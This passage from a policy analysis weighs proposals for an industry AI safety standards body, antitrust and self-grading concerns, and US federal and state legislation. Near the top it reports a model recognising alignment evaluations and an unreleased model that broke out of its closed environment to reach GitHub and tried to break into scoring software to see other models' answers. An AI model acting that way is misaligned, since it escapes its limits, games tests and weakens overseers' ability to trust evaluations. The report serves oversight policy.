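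A more basic problem is that models can recognise evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Examiners can't assume that a model behaves the same way when it suspects a test, so a good score is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

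Hassabis would have the body update its tests about every three months and eventually write some that developers never see. This would stop a company from training its model on the answers. It would help less with a model that recognises an unfamiliar test by its artificial setting.

Tests can also miss behaviour that appears only during long tasks. OpenAI found this with an unreleased model that was told to post some results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model was working in a closed environment without full internet access. It spent an hour finding weaknesses there and used them to reach GitHub. On another task, it looked for a way to break into the scoring software and see answers that other models had submitted. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused the model's use and developed new safeguards because its existing evaluations had missed this kind of behaviour.

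Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying how a company tests and monitors its models over time, rather than one model's score on one day. They would also label early results as provisional. This suits the state of the science, but certifying management systems had no discernible effect in Responsible Care, and a company can follow its procedures and still release a dangerous model.

Some useful standards don't require anyone to know what score is safe. SAFA's planned guidelines for reporting incidents are one example. Developers could also agree to report which safeguards were on during a test and how they scored refusals. Like the oil industry's standard pipe threads, these rules would let people compare and combine work from different companies, and no company would have to give up much. Meanwhile, the body could test for a few well-understood dangers and add pass marks as the evidence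 improved. Legislators who want a pass mark for every model within a year or two would probably get one that is a poor measure of safety.

### The cartel charge

Aidan Gomez of Cohere agrees that AI needs rules, but he objected to an antitrust waiver and accused the largest American developers of forming "a cartel by any other name". Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* presents his main comparison, which is with credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the SEC designated three firms as official raters without publishing how another firm could qualify. The three firms took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated. They were still the only official raters 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

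The comparison applies most directly to the auditors that SAFA would approve, since developers would presumably pay them. If SAFA kept a short list and vague criteria, it could repeat both mistakes. It could deal with the barrier to entry by publishing criteria that any competent organisation could meet. To address the payment problem, Anthropic suggests in its framework a pooled fund, ratings for evaluators and, in important cases, random assignment. A company then couldn't shop around for the most generous evaluator.

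Hassabis's proposal would partly address the cost of testing for smaller developers by exempting models below the frontier. Any organisation whose model met the benchmarks would count as a frontier lab. But his body would set the benchmarks, so companies on its board could set the threshold where it suited them. For this reason, Thomas would leave that decision to the federal supervisor. He also thinks taking part would cost little compared with the computing power needed to train a frontier model. Axios is more worried about start-ups, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that certification would require.

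Gomez told an investment conference in Toronto that solutions should come from the public and government in consultation with industry, as Karadeglia and Lord reported in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026). He also praised Trump's opposition to self-regulation. But Trump had at that point offered no binding public rules to replace it, so in the short run Trump's opposition left each company to judge itself.

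### Would companies be grading themselves?

Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, called Hassabis's plan a "self-serving roadmap", a separate objection that would apply even if every developer could join. Critics of FINRA offer some evidence for this suspicion. In the first year that FINRA had the power to mark high-risk brokerages as restricted, it marked none. SLCG, a consultancy that advises lawyers in securities cases, identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. FINRA's former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

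Thomas replies that rivals have their own reasons to want strict enforcement, because each rule burdens some developers more than others and at least one company will usually gain if the body enforces it. This is plausible for a single rule, but companies that expect to need leniency later may agree to go easy on each other. His proposal also includes a supervisor that could punish the body for failing to enforce its rules and could act directly against a developer.

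Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work instead. Only funders outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" means. Developers would pay for shared testing equipment, and organisations that serve the public interest would run the evaluations. Each developer would sign a multi-year agreement to provide both money and access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either. This is the most thorough answer to the objection that developers would be grading themselves. It also gives developers the least control over an institution they would be paying for, and a voluntary body has to persuade them to accept so little control.

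Others think the main danger is that the body would have no power. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, said that "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He pointed to international committees on banking and money laundering, which he thinks worked because countries faced consequences for ignoring them. Senator Bernie Sanders also called for binding international rules, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

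Supporters of an industry body usually reply with practical arguments. Congress could in theory let an agency take industry funding and pay engineers $1 million a year, but Thomas notes that it has never done so. David Sacks, the former White House adviser who generally opposes regulation, preferred an industry body to direct government control. Kahn listed FINRA's faults but concluded that something like it might be the best option available under the Trump administration.

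Even a strict body might examine too few kinds of risk. Every design concentrates on catastrophic risks, and Google would leave matters such as jobs, privacy and children's safety to other laws. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear. They would reserve money to study effects on people's rights. That might earn more trust, but it would also give a new organisation much more to do before it had learned to test for catastrophic risks.

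### Where enforcement could come from

Members of Congress have been drafting possible answers since at least June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a bipartisan draft, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. By early December there were three major proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes how they differ:

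| Proposal | Main difference | Possible role for an industry body |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Could supply standards for companies to adopt |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Could develop tests for the regulator to use |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm to others from a model's unintended actions | Could train evaluators and agree on methods |

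The last column is a judgement about how the pieces might fit together. Schiff's bill comes closest to the agency that Amodei wanted. The SAFE AI Act would reach further into companies' work and could let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

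States have acted sooner but required less. Amodei lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic supported as part of its push for transparency. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that stricter state bills had failed, while modest ones close to what companies already did had become law. Under these laws, a state can penalize a company for breaking its published promises, which SAFA can't do, but the laws do less about a company that promises too little.

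A common standard could help there, because if SAFA defined what a safety plan must contain and its members adopted that definition in their own plans, a state might be able to hold them to it. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes building a national framework on the state laws and making CAISI the main federal safety institution. Anthropic would support Congress replacing state rules only with a federal system at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals.

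The president could also give an industry body some force without new legislation. Thomas suggests using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, who would write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI. Federal agencies would then buy only from companies that followed the approved version. A developer could still decline to sign and give up its government contracts, and binding that developer would take an act of Congress.
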